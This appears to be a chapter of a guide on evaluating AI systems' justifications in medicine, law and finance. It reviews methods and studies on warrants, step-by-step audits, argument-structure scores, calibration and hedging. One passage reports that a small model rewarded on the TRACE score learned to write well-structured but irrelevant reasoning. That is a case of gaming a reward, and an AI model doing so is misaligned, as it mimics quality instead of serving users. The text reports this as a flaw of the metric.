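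The students could not see the patients' records, so they had to assume that the predictions were correct and the quotations genuine. But in the researchers' automated tests, even the best version of EviGen produced explanations that passed every check on quotations and reasoning only 68.3 per cent of the time. An explanation failed if it missed just one of 22 checks, so many of the failures may have been minor, but the students had no way to tell which explanations were faulty. Li and colleagues describe the pilot as preliminary, and seven ratings are too few to establish a difference as small as that between 3.49 and 3.34.

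### Testing a checker on familiar work

Published error rates are measured on other people's documents, so an organisation that relies on a checker should measure the checker's error rate on its own. It can take claims that an expert has confirmed, alter some by adding a detail or strengthening a word, mix them with the unaltered ones, and see which the checker flags. The same test works for software and colleagues.

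Small tests give only a rough estimate of how often a checker misses unsupported claims. If a checker misses 3 of 20 altered claims, the estimated miss rate is 15 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 38 per cent. If it misses 15 of 100, the interval narrows to about 9 to 24 per cent. Even a checker that misses one in ten altered claims could catch all 20 in a small test.

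People who know that a document contains planted errors will probably read it more carefully than usual, so it is better to insert the altered claims into routine work, after readers have agreed that this may happen, and remove them before the document leaves the office.

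## Checking that the conclusion follows from the reasons

A justification can report real sources accurately and still not support its conclusion. In an invented example, a café owner in England asks an AI system whether she can still sue a builder for breach of contract over a badly laid floor. The system says she can, "because the limitation period is six years and you discovered the fault two years ago". Both facts are true, but the period normally runs from the breach. The builder laid the floor eight years ago, so her claim is probably out of time.

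Misleading scientific claims often cite a genuine study but misread it, for example by generalising too far from the results. Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, tested language models on 84 false claims of this kind. Given the full study and detailed fact-checking instructions, GPT-5 called the claims incorrect in 74.6 per cent of its attempts, compared with 32.5 per cent when the instructions were shorter. Claude Opus 4.7 never exceeded 44.6 per cent, so a model can be given the right source and still miss a bad inference.

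### Writing out the missing warrant

The answer given to the café owner fails because its warrant, a rule the system never stated, is wrong. To write out the warrant, the evaluator combines the reasons and the conclusion in an "if … then" sentence and replaces specific people and things with general categories: "If someone discovered a breach of contract less than six years ago, they can still sue."

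The rule has to be general enough to test. "If this café owner discovered this fault two years ago, she can still sue" only repeats the argument, and nobody could look it up. But "People can sue over anything they discovered recently" is so broad that refuting it would not be a fair test of the answer. Hitchcock advises evaluators to look for an established rule that would make the conclusion follow from the reasons.

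An evaluator can test the rule in two ways. One is to look for its backing, which here means reading the Limitation Act 1980 and finding that the six years start at the breach. The other is to imagine a case in which the reasons are true and the conclusion is false, such as a fault that nobody could see for the first six years. Evaluators who don't know the field well can try this second test without looking up the law, although failing to think of a counterexample proves little.

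If the rule does not support the conclusion, another rule may. When a builder deliberately conceals a fault, the period does not start until the client discovers it or could reasonably have done so. That rule would support the answer only if the builder had deliberately concealed the fault, which the system did not mention. The evaluator should therefore ask the café owner whether the builder hid anything.

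The evaluator should also accept sound reasoning that an expert would not have used. Ghafoor and colleagues divided the GPT-5 explanations that reached the right verdict into 158 lines of reasoning. Only 19 per cent matched the line a human fact-checker had taken, but the researchers accepted 81.6 per cent overall, because most of the others were also faithful to the study, relevant to the claim and sufficient to reject it. GPT-5 was one of the three models that judged relevance and sufficiency, which may have raised the share accepted.

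### Having a model write the warrant

Software can write out warrants too. *WarrantScore* (Mori, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026) tries this on peer reviews, the reports in which scientists assess one another's papers. In one of its examples, a reviewer rejects a paper because many studies have already examined its topic. The unstated rule, that papers on well-studied topics should not be accepted, is less convincing once it is written down.

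The method first pairs each claim in a review with its evidence. One language model writes a warrant for the pair, and a second accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the first model tries again, up to three times in all. A third model rates the plausibility of the accepted warrant from 1 to 4, which the method converts to a number between 0.25 and 1. A claim without evidence gets 0. The final score is

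WarrantScore = (sum of the ratings / number of claims) × number of words in the review

A 400-word review with four claims rated 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 would therefore score 0.5 × 400, or 200.

Mori and colleagues compared this score with people's ratings of two sets of reviews. People had marked the claims and evidence in the first set, and software had marked them in the second.

| Measure | Correlation, 50 reviews | Correlation, 509 reviews |
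|---|---|---|
| WarrantScore, with GPT-5 rating the warrants | 0.82 | 0.27 |
| The same formula with random ratings | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| Share of claims with any evidence × length | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Length alone | 0.77 | 0.33 |

The correlation of 0.82 is only slightly higher than that of random ratings or a word count. On the larger set, the ratings outperform random ones by a wider margin, but length alone outperforms both. Multiplying by length also makes the score easy to inflate. When the researchers appended a redundant summary to 1,000 reviews, the average WarrantScore rose from 105 to 175, while the average rating before multiplication rose only from 0.26 to 0.27. The rating before multiplication is therefore the better number to use.

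The method gives a claim full marks if the model fails three times to write an acceptable warrant, on the assumption that evidence supports whatever claim it accompanies. An evaluator should do the opposite and give the lowest mark to a step for which nobody can find an acceptable warrant.

Models may still be good at drafting warrants for a person to test. Mori and colleagues cite the earlier study by Gupta and colleagues, in which two experts accepted 61.7 per cent of the warrants GPT-4 wrote and 45.5 per cent of those people wrote. Among other things, a warrant had to explain the whole link between the reason and the conclusion, not be trivial, and be something the conclusion depended on. The experts could accept a warrant without believing it, so an accepted warrant may be false, and the evaluator still has to look for its backing.

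### Tracing every step back to the case

The conclusion of a long justification may depend on an early inference that failed. Kohli, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering*, developed an automated audit that traces these dependencies without needing a reference answer for comparison.

The audit splits an explanation into segments at its punctuation. In the medical test, these segments averaged about 40 words. The first segment is the patient's details or the mathematical problem, and it is the only one the audit takes as given.

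A language model then compares each segment with earlier ones, singly and in pairs, and labels the link between them:

| Label | Meaning | What the audit does with the link |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | The earlier text establishes the later segment | Keeps it |
| Implied | The earlier text makes the later segment plausible | Keeps it if the nearest earlier segment is one or two places back |
| Neutral | The earlier text gives too little support | Discards it |
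| Contradiction | The two cannot both be true | Keeps it as evidence against the later segment |

The model receives only the two sides of the link. It is instructed not to use the rest of the explanation or to assume that a segment is right because it appears later.

The last stage uses fixed rules and no language model. A program searches backwards from each segment for a complete path to the patient's details. A segment may have several possible supports, and one good one is enough. But if that support consists of two earlier segments together, both need complete paths. The audit marks the segment "supported" if it finds a complete path, "unsupported" if there are links but none leads all the way back, and "orphan" if there is no usable link.

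In one test case, a patient's testicular pain had gone away. He had a mild varicocele, a swelling of the veins above the testicle, and a narrowed urinary opening. The table shows six of the nine segments a language model wrote about him, with the verdicts of the audit and the physicians.

| Segment | Content | Audit | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The history suggests a benign cause | Supported | Too vague |
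| 4 | The varicocele matters because it can cause aching | Supported | Correct |
| 5 | An emergency is unlikely | Orphan | Correct |
| 8 | Reassure the patient and monitor him periodically | Unsupported | Flawed |
| 9 | Record the narrowing and investigate if symptoms develop | Orphan | Correct |
| 10 | No more imaging or referral to a surgeon | Unsupported | Wrong, because he needs a yearly ultrasound |

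The audit flagged both pieces of bad advice, but not for the physicians' reasons. Segments 4 and 5 together could have supported segment 8, but it failed because segment 5 itself had no support. The physicians thought segment 5 was fine. They objected that the plan left out tests the patient needed, which the audit could not detect. Adding support for segment 5 could have satisfied the audit without improving the advice.

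### How many flawed steps the audit caught

To test the audit, Kohli and colleagues built UroReason from 40 real cases in paediatric urology. A small language model recommended the next step for each patient and explained why. A senior and a junior physician then labelled 160 of the resulting 305 segments correct and 145 wrong, vague or only partly true. The researchers either asked a language model directly whether each segment was sound or had it label links for the audit, and compared the two methods.

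| Checker | Flawed segments flagged | Sound segments flagged | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, judging directly | 4.1% | 4.4% | 0.079 |
| Qwen3-30B, within the audit | 51.0% | 40.6% | 0.549 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, judging directly | 20.7% | 5.0% | 0.340 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, within the audit | 64.1% | 47.5% | 0.577 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, judging directly | 40.7% | 10.0% | 0.560 |

The researchers treat sound segments as the ones to detect, so the first column of figures, which they call specificity, is the share of flawed segments that each judge flagged. Qwen3-30B's specificity as a direct judge was 0.041, so it flagged about 6 of the 145 flawed segments. All eight direct judges flagged fewer than half of them.

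The balanced score is the harmonic mean of two shares, the sound segments accepted (a) and the flawed segments flagged (b):

Balanced score = 2ab / (a + b)

The score is low if a judge misses most flawed segments or flags most sound ones, so a judge that accepts nearly everything scores close to zero. The audit raised Qwen3-30B's score from 0.079 to 0.549, slightly above the 0.5 that a coin toss would get. With the audit, the model still flagged four in ten sound segments.

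The score also favours a checker that makes both kinds of mistake equally often. GPT-OSS-120B within the audit had the highest balanced score, but only 55 per cent of its 169 or so flags were right, compared with 48 per cent for flagging segments at random. Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised about 75 flags, of which 79 per cent were right. It missed more flawed segments, but anyone with limited time would do better to follow its flags. The audit suits a reader who is prepared to reread more than half the text to miss fewer errors.

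The audit helped less in mathematics. Kohli and colleagues tested it on 100 solutions to olympiad-level problems, containing 916 segments, from the existing Hard2Verify set. It raised the balanced scores of the two weaker judges, Qwen3-30B and Gemma 4, but lowered those of GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B. DeepSeek V4 Flash achieved the best result, 0.724, when judging directly. It scored only 0.434 on the urology cases, so a judge's performance in mathematics is a poor guide to its performance in medicine.

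### Broken chains and unanchored claims

The audit's labels differed between the two subjects. The ranges below cover the four models that labelled links.

| | Orphan | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0–32.0% | 22.9–33.2% |
| Paediatric urology | 37.7–46.2% | 6.2–9.8% |

In mathematics, failed segments were about as likely to have a broken chain of support as no support at all. In urology, there were four to seven times as many orphaned segments as unsupported ones. The clinical explanations introduced plausible observations and recommendations without connecting them to the patient.

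When a chain of reasoning breaks, it helps to find the earliest bad step, because correcting it may also fix every later step that depends on it. An unanchored claim has no earlier step to correct, so the evaluator has to ask which fact about the patient, or which outside source, supports it.

The audit's design may explain part of the contrast. A mathematical solution is meant to contain everything it needs, whereas a doctor relies on medical knowledge that isn't written in a patient's notes. The rule about distance may also matter. All the patient's details are in the first segment, so an implied link from those details alone is kept only for the next two segments. Clinical reasoning relied more on implied links than mathematical reasoning did, so its later segments are more likely to be orphans. That could be what happened to segment 5, which rested on the absence of fever and other symptoms.

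The audit never compares a statement with the outside world. If an explanation starts from a false premise and the later steps follow logically from it, the audit can mark all of those steps as supported. The test also covered only 40 cases, all in urology. Two physicians from the same clinic labelled them, and one model wrote every explanation, so the pattern could partly reflect that model's style. Nobody has tried the audit on legal or financial advice, though Kohli and colleagues suggest doing so.

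### Scoring an explanation by its parts

Another approach is to identify the parts of the argument and give the whole a score. Kim and Yang (2026), in *TRACE*, apply it to the working that a language model writes before its answer. A small model labels each sentence with one or more of Toulmin's six parts, or with two further labels that draw on the psychologist John Flavell's account of how people supervise their own thinking. "Monitoring" covers remarks such as "wait, I need to be more careful", and "evaluation" covers judgements that a result is right or wrong. The score is

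TRACE = 0.7 × V + 0.3 × C

V measures how closely each sentence's labels match a list of approved combinations, averaged over all the sentences. A plain claim gets 1, and a claim with a qualifier gets 0.5. C measures how one sentence leads to the next:

C = ½ × ((good transitions − bad transitions) / all transitions + 1)

A step from a warrant to a claim counts as good, and one from monitoring to a qualifier counts as bad. If an explanation has ten transitions, four good and one bad, C is 0.65. If V is 0.8, the TRACE score is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.65, or about 0.76. Kim and Yang gave V the larger weight because they think the order of sentences matters little unless the sentences are well formed.

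Across seven models and 39 sets of test questions, a model's average TRACE score on a set had a correlation of 0.741 with its accuracy. But the sets vary in difficulty, and models may simply write tidier working on easy questions. An evaluator choosing between two explanations of the same problem needs to know whether the score works when the questions are the same. Some pairs of results in the study also raise doubts about the score.

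| Questions | Model | Accuracy | TRACE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | DeepSeek-R1 | 92% | 0.581 |
| AIME | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 32% | 0.582 |
| College mathematics | DeepSeek-R1 | 98% | 0.565 |
| College mathematics | Qwen-Turbo | 49% | 0.572 |

Across all seven models, the correlation is about 0.32 on AIME but 0.92 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Seven models are too few for either figure to be precise. The overall correlation is also probably overstated, because Kim and Yang tried many lists of good and bad transitions and kept the one that correlated best with accuracy.

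The score is worst at separating right answers from wrong ones in the fields where professionals might want to use it. Correct answers scored 0.071 higher on average than incorrect ones in the natural sciences, but only 0.044 higher in medicine and health and 0.038 higher in business, economics and law.

TRACE also identifies warrants poorly. When three researchers labelled 400 sentences by hand, the model found 54 per cent of the sentences they called warrants, and 60 per cent of its warrant labels were right. Its F1 score for warrants, which combines the two rates, was 0.547, the lowest for any part. Even a perfect labeller could find only the warrants stated in a text, and the rule behind a bad inference is usually unstated.

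The approved list leaves out rebuttals and qualifiers, which careful professionals need. One model correctly diagnosed a psychiatric patient and ruled out an alternative because he had not been through a stressful event. The sentence ruling out the alternative got 0 for V, and the whole explanation scored only 0.42. Another model scored 0.86 for a well-organised explanation of a wrong chemistry answer. It had assumed that oxygen reacts faster in acid, and the rest of the explanation followed from that assumption.

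The same gap appeared when Kim and Yang rewarded a small model for its TRACE score and the length of its working. The model learned to write well-structured but irrelevant reasoning. When they also rewarded correct answers, it solved 84.7 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 77.9 per cent when trained without the TRACE score. Good structure seems worth encouraging, but only alongside a check on the answer.

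### Grading the parts of a diagnosis

A grader can also judge how good each part is, not only whether it is present. *From Answers to Arguments* (Zhan, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses three language-model judges to rate diagnostic explanations. The judges score each of Toulmin's six parts from 1 to 5, using criteria such as whether the evidence is complete, whether the warrant makes medical sense and whether the explanation deals with other possible diagnoses. The overall "TrustScore", on a scale from 0 to 100, averages five of the parts and leaves out the diagnosis, which gets a separate score.

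Scoring diagnoses and reasoning separately is useful because models with similar diagnosis scores can differ in how well they reason. The researchers trained one language model in several ways and tested it on 897 published cases. One version, trained on ordinary step-by-step explanations, scored 32.1 for its diagnoses and 60.8 for its reasoning. Another, trained in stages on arguments laid out in Toulmin's form, scored 32.6 for its diagnoses and 72.8 for its reasoning.

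It is harder to say how much better the second version's reasoning was. Zhan and colleagues had used the same grading system to select the arguments it learned from, so its higher score may partly reflect that training. In a test on 50 cases, clinicians who didn't know which version had written each explanation also preferred the second version, and their ratings correlated with the automatic ones at 0.74. But they used the same Toulmin-based form, and they agreed with one another only moderately (0.63, where 1 is perfect). They also rated the staged version ten points higher than one trained by reinforcement learning, while the automatic grader had rated the two almost level. The grader may therefore be good enough to find weak explanations, but it is not precise enough to rank similar ones.

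### Professional layout

Lawyers and soldiers often put the conclusion first. American law students learn a layout called CREAC (conclusion, rule, explanation, analysis, conclusion), and the US military uses "bottom line up front". Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Thinking" to "Justifying"*, built the Structured Explainability Framework (SEF) on these conventions. SEF includes instructions for writing a justification and six measures for scoring one, which they tested on yes-or-no questions in law, medicine and finance.

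The measures search for patterns in the text.

| Measure | Full marks if the text … |
|---|---|
| Answer first and last | has the answer in both its first and its last 200 characters |
| Answer clarity | contains a phrase such as "My answer is: Yes" |
| Conclusion isolation | has a heading such as "Conclusion:" |
| Domain terminology | uses at least five terms from a professional word list |
| Link to evidence | has at least three phrases such as "based on", plus a sign of analysis |
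| Specific facts | has at least four numbers, quotations or similar details, and at most one vague word such as "possibly" |

Qian and colleagues group the last three under "faithfulness", but counting phrases cannot show which reasons produced an answer or whether the conclusion follows from the reasons given. The earlier reply said that the kidney patient should avoid ibuprofen because she takes vitamin D tablets. If it stated the answer at both ends, added the heading "Conclusion:" and finished with "My answer is: No", it would get full marks on the first three measures. It could gain more marks by mentioning the dose of vitamin D and including the phrase "based on her record". A reader could use the measures to check that a justification is easy to navigate, but would still have to test its warrant.

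All six measures correlated with correct answers, with correlations between 0.20 and 0.42, across 90,608 outputs from four models with 12 to 14 billion parameters. The models' average accuracy was 83.9 per cent when they followed the SEF instructions, 80.9 per cent when they gave only an answer, and 78.6 per cent when they reasoned step by step first.

The researchers then removed parts of the instructions to see which ones mattered. Average accuracy fell by 4.3 percentage points without the instructions on terminology, evidence and specific facts. It fell by 32.9 points, to 51 per cent, without the instructions on layout, and by 22.5 points when they removed only the separate conclusion. The researchers take this as evidence that the improvement comes mainly from structure.

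It may instead show that the scoring program could no longer find the answers. The layout instructions require the model to end with "My answer is: [Yes/No]". Without that line, the program might miss a correct answer within a paragraph. The results on the financial questions support this explanation. Accuracy there fell to 35.1 per cent, although guessing would be right about half the time and the same models scored 94.3 per cent when they gave only an answer. Removing headings is unlikely to have made them so much worse at judging whether financial news was good or bad.

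The results on hearsay evidence complicate this explanation. Accuracy on those questions barely changed, from 54.5 to 53.8 per cent, but it should have dropped sharply if the program had marked every missing answer wrong. A program that recorded missing answers as "no" could produce both results, because it would count them as correct whenever the right answer was "no". Qian and colleagues do not explain how they extracted the answers. Mishandled missing answers could also have inflated the correlations for the first two measures, since both depend on finding the model's answer in the text.

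Someone could settle this by reading a few hundred outputs and recording the answer each one gave. If the models had mostly kept their right answers, the layout helped the scoring program and did not improve the reasoning. The layout might still help a busy reader find the answer, but Qian and colleagues warn that a well-structured justification can make a wrong answer more convincing.

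## Checking qualifications and stated confidence

A conclusion can follow from good reasons and still claim too much. *Neurosymbolic Clinical Reasoning* (Marcos, Tzavellos and Nanda, 2026) cites a trial in which adults with obesity lost an average of 14.9 per cent of their weight on the drug semaglutide. An AI system that tells a doctor "Semaglutide will help this patient lose weight" has good evidence but leaves out every qualification. A more careful answer would be "In adults without diabetes, semaglutide very likely leads to weight loss, unless stomach trouble forces the patient to stop."

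| Words | What they do | How to test them |
|---|---|---|
| "Very likely" | State how probable the claim is | Count how often the system is right when it uses these words |
| "In adults without diabetes" | Limit the cases the claim covers | Compare them with the people in the source, then with the patient |
| "Unless stomach trouble forces the patient to stop" | Name what would defeat the claim | Look for other exceptions that the answer omits |

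### Calibration

A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, a model that reports 70 per cent confidence on a set of questions should get about 70 per cent of them right (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025, *How Calibrated Are OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini?*).

Suppose a hospital collects 50 answers that an AI system called "very likely", and specialists find that 35 (70 per cent) are correct. If the hospital's doctors take "very likely" to mean 90 per cent, they will expect 5 errors when there are actually 15. Because the sample is small, the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, running from about 55 to 82 per cent, which excludes 90 per cent but includes 80 per cent.

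Until the hospital has more data, its doctors should read "very likely" from this system as "right about seven times in ten" and check such answers before acting if a mistake would be serious. The figure applies only to this system and this type of question, so the hospital should repeat the count for each new version.

The hospital should also check the system's other phrases. The following figures are invented too.

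| Phrase | Doctors take it to mean | Answers | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90% | 50 | 35 (70%) | 20 points |
| Probably | 70% | 30 | 21 (70%) | 0 points |
| Possibly | 40% | 20 | 14 (70%) | 30 points |

The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers:

0.5 × 20 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 30 = 16 percentage points

The system could reduce this error to zero by calling every answer "70 per cent likely", but the doctors would still not know which answers to check. To help them choose, its confidence has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, a property called discrimination.

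*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) reports that two language models were strongly overconfident on multiple-choice questions, and that rescaling their confidence with a single number removed most of the calibration error. But letting a model skip the questions it was least sure of helped substantially only for the most accurate model.

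### Stated confidence on medical questions

On a Chinese nursing exam, four AI systems gave nearly all their answers a confidence score of 8 or more. The table uses the counts in *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination* (2025).

| System | Correct overall | Correct when confidence was 8 or more | Wrong answers with confidence of 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
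| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 86.5% | 87.2% | 30 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 85.2% | 85.8% | 33 of 35 |
| GPT-4o | 70.0% | 71.1% | 67 of 71 |
| Sider Fusion | 63.7% | 65.8% | 76 of 86 |

For three of the four, high scores were significantly more common among right answers than wrong ones. But the difference was too small to help a reader much, since GPT-4o gave low scores to only 4 of its 71 wrong answers.

Results were similar when AI systems answered questions about radiology reports. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* (2026), the highest correlation between stated certainty and accuracy was 0.124, where 1 would be a perfect match. Grok rated its certainty 10 out of 10 for 69.2 per cent of its answers.

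Other studies look more encouraging. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (2025) reports a calibration error below 10 per cent for GPT-4o on 2,487 US medical exam questions, compared with more than 40 per cent for the small model Phi-3 Mini. This is compatible with the nursing results. A model that states 90 per cent confidence every time and is right 85 per cent of the time has a low calibration error but no discrimination, because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

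*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) reports that, on most of the datasets tested, stated confidence tracked diagnostic accuracy as GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 received more information about a patient. A doctor could therefore take rising confidence as a sign that the extra information had helped, but would still need other evidence that a particular diagnosis was right.

Stated confidence seems to lose even this value on harder questions. In *Just how sure are you?* (2026), two small models answered questions about medical images. When the questions needed several steps of clinical reasoning, the models' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) attributes the problem to training models to follow instructions and give answers people prefer, which raises accuracy but inflates confidence.

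Newer models may be better calibrated. On a set of very hard questions, Han and colleagues found much lower calibration errors for o3 and o4-mini than for their predecessors. These studies cover medical or general questions, so a law firm should count how many of its own system's "very likely" answers are right and wrong before relying on that label.

### How readers interpret hedges

Most people see words such as "probably" rather than confidence scores. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, asked GPT-4o and two Llama models multiple-choice questions on a wide range of subjects and told them to express certainty or uncertainty in their answers. Across five languages, 15 per cent of GPT-4o's most strongly worded answers were wrong. In English the figure was 11 per cent, compared with about 19 per cent of all its answers,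 so its strongly worded answers were somewhat more likely to be right. The Llama models were about equally accurate whatever wording they used.

The researchers then gave bilingual participants difficult geography questions with only the beginning of a model's reply, such as "I think it's…". Participants chose whether to rely on the model or look up the answer. They relied on it less when it hedged, but the same people were more likely to ignore a hedge in Japanese than in English. The experiment measured their response to the wording alone, whereas a doctor would also have the model's reasons to consider.

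According to Rathi and colleagues, people rely most on plain answers with no expression of certainty, and models rarely add one unless asked. Readers may therefore treat a missing qualifier as a sign of certainty, although its absence doesn't show how confident the model is.

Even when a model hedges, readers disagree about what the hedge means. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites research in which people took "possible" to mean anything from 17 to 89 per cent, with an average of 42. They also read the same phrase as a higher probability when the event was common, or when its consequences were more severe than those of an equally common event. A "possible stroke" may therefore sound more likely than an equally probable "possible headache".

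*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) adds that most models' hedges are poorly calibrated by default, though prompting or further training can improve them. An organisation can reduce confusion about what hedges mean by agreeing on a probability for each phrase, but it still has to check whether the system's answers are correct as often as those probabilities imply.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

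OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company wants its models to behave. In the version of October 2025, OpenAI (2025) tells models to express uncertainty whenever it would, or should, influence what the user does. They should be more explicit when they are less certain or when a wrong answer could do more harm. The document ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
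2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

Under the ranking, a model does better to hedge when it might be wrong and to decline when it probably is. But the ranking only orders the outcomes, without specifying how much worse each one is than the last, so it doesn't determine how low a model's confidence must fall before it should stop answering.

By default, models should use everyday phrases such as "I think" and avoid percentages unless the user or developer asks for them. They should also round uncertain figures. OpenAI accepts the answer that 100–150 species of large animals died out during the last ice age, but not that 127 did. Everyday phrases suit casual conversation, but a professional who needs to compare risks should ask for a percentage, because "possible" covers a wide range of probabilities. The professional should then test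 that percentage against past answers, as with any other statement of confidence.

In OpenAI's *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) report overall compliance with the Model Spec of 72 per cent for GPT-4o and 87 per cent for GPT-5.4 Thinking on 596 prompts, with another OpenAI model as the grader. These figures cover the whole Model Spec, so they do not show how often the models hedge when they should. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August 2026 revision of the Model Spec with a new section on being clear about capabilities and limits, so the current rules may differ from those of October 2025.

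### Comparing the scope with the source

To test a claim's scope, an evaluator can list the people, places, dates and circumstances that the source covers and those that the claim covers. The citation check may already have found claims that go beyond their sources, but the person asking must also fall within the source's scope. According to Marcos and colleagues, the semaglutide studies mainly involved adults without diabetes, so an answer can describe the studies accurately and still give weak support for treating a patient who has diabetes.

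A claim may also hold only for a limited time. People tend to regain weight after they stop taking semaglutide, so "leads to weight loss" needs the words "while treatment continues". In law, claims are usually limited by jurisdiction, date and type of contract or party.

A claim's scope can also be too narrow. If a court's ruling covers all tenants and an AI system reports that it covers tenants of flats, the claim is true, but someone who rents a house may give up a good case.

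### Exceptions the answer leaves out

Checking each claim against its source will not reveal a missing exception, because every sentence in the answer may still be accurate. In the radiology study, for example, models left out acute findings such as new blood clots in a vein.

The evaluator also has to list the important points in the source and look for each one in the answer. For a statute, this means reading the words after "unless" and "except" and any section that limits the rule. For a court decision, it means looking up later decisions that cite it, especially those that reached the opposite result. For a diagnosis, it means asking which other conditions would explain the same findings and which test would tell them apart.

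Few answers have room for every exception. A useful test of which ones matter is whether leaving them out would materially change the user's understanding. This test comes from the Model Spec, which applies it only to deliberate omissions. Marcos and colleagues apply the same evidence on semaglutide to three invented patients, all with obesity, and show how the exceptions that matter depend on the patient.

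| Patient's other condition | Relevant risk | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Prescribe |
| A stomach or bowel condition | Stomach and bowel side effects | Undecided |
| A history of depression | Conflicting reports of psychiatric harm | Withhold |

In the system Marcos and colleagues propose, a language model collects the evidence and a program with fixed rules weighs it. If there are reasons on only one side, that side wins, so omissions are dangerous. If the language model missed the reports of psychiatric harm, nothing would count against the drug, and the program would recommend it for the patient with depression. The system has not yet been tested on real cases.

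The "undecided" result is worth copying because, when the evidence does not settle a question, giving the doctor both sides is better than picking one to seem helpful.

### Recommendations with no known right answer

Evaluators cannot calculate calibration for a recommendation when no right answer exists or none will be available in time. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) instead tests whether a model's recommendation stays the same when the question changes. Vardi and Sedoc use "epistemic warrant" to mean the range of circumstances in which a recommendation has support, which differs from Toulmin's warrant, the rule that connects grounds to a claim.

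One of the researchers' examples is whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students. Suppose a model chooses the laptop. They would repeat the question ten times, then rephrase it, for example by reversing the order of the options or asking which is worse. Next they would ask about eight narrower cases, such as engineering students, and eight broader or related ones, such as high-school students. The grade depends on the stage at which the model first changes its recommendation.

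| Grade | Where the recommendation first changes | What the reader still has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| No Warrant | When the question is repeated or reworded | Whether there is any basis for the recommendation |
| Conditional Warrant | In a narrower case | Which narrower case applies |
| Basic Warrant | In a broader or related case | Whether the real situation goes beyond the question |
| Strong Warrant | Nowhere in the tests | Whether the model is consistently wrong, or the tests missed something |

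Vardi and Sedoc graded seven models on 100 questions about everyday and professional choices. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with 36 recommendations graded Strong and 25 graded No Warrant. Llama 3.1 8B had 81 graded No Warrant.

A single change of recommendation fails a stage, so the lowest grade, No Warrant, is easy to get. The first two stages involve about 14 queries. If each query had an independent 5 per cent chance of producing a stray reversal, about half of all recommendations would be graded No Warrant (1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51). The researchers also record how many queries failed at each stage, so readers can tell one stray reversal from ten.

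The grades provide information that stated confidence does not. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4 mini were asked whether a musician does better to sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat one. Both reported 100 per cent confidence, yet both changed their recommendation when the researchers repeated the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 reported only 45 per cent confidence in its choice between Spanish and Russian as the more useful language to learn, but never changed that choice.

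To check the grades, Vardi and Sedoc asked about 21 people each question. Higher grades went with more agreement among the people, and the relationship was significant for six of the seven models. But agreement doesn't prove that an answer is right, and it sometimes diverged from the grades. For example, people split almost evenly on whether an electric car or a train uses less energy per person, while both Claude models got a Strong grade for their answers.

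In a second test, experts decided in advance which grade each of 40 other questions deserved. The models' grades matched the experts' exactly on 30 to 60 per cent of the questions, depending on the model, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance.

Even a Strong grade does not justify relying on a recommendation, because a model with a fixed bias would give the same bad advice every time and pass every test. Vardi and Sedoc describe the grade as one input into the decision and would ask for more checking when the stakes are high or the decision is hard to reverse. A Conditional grade may be the most practical result, because the narrower case that changed the recommendation shows the reader which fact to establish.

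### When to mark hedges down

An AI system can avoid false statements by hedging everything. "Ibuprofen may be unsuitable for some patients with kidney problems" is true, but a doctor can't use it to decide whether a 68-year-old with a filtration rate of 24 should take the drug. An evaluator can detect blanket hedging by checking whether the same sentence would fit if the patient's results were different, or whether the system hedges as much on easy questions as on hard ones.

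The same problem affects a statistical method called conformal prediction, which replaces a single answer with a set of answers large enough to include the right one in a chosen share of cases, such as 90 per cent. In the Arabic and English study, the sets met their target every time but were informative only when the model was accurate. A set can include the right answer simply by listing every option, which doesn't help a doctor choose between them.

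Scoring systems treat hedges differently. TRACE gives a qualified claim half the marks of a plain one, and Qian and colleagues' measure of specific facts allows at most one vague word for full marks. By contrast, a guideline panel that uses GRADE has to say when its recommendation is weak, and US tax lawyers often have to say how likely a position is to survive a challenge. Treasury regulations define one standard phrase for this, "more likely than not", as a chance of more than 50 per cent.

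Exams that give one mark for a right answer and none for anything else also discourage caution, because a guess might earn a mark while "I don't know" never can. *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness* (2025) proposes a score that distinguishes a model leaning towards a wrong answer from one leaning towards "I don't know".

The Brier score, an older measure, penalises both too much confidence and too little:

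Penalty = (stated confidence − result)²

The result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The table applies the formula to the hospital's 50 answers, 35 of which were correct.

| Stated confidence | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Average over the 50 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |

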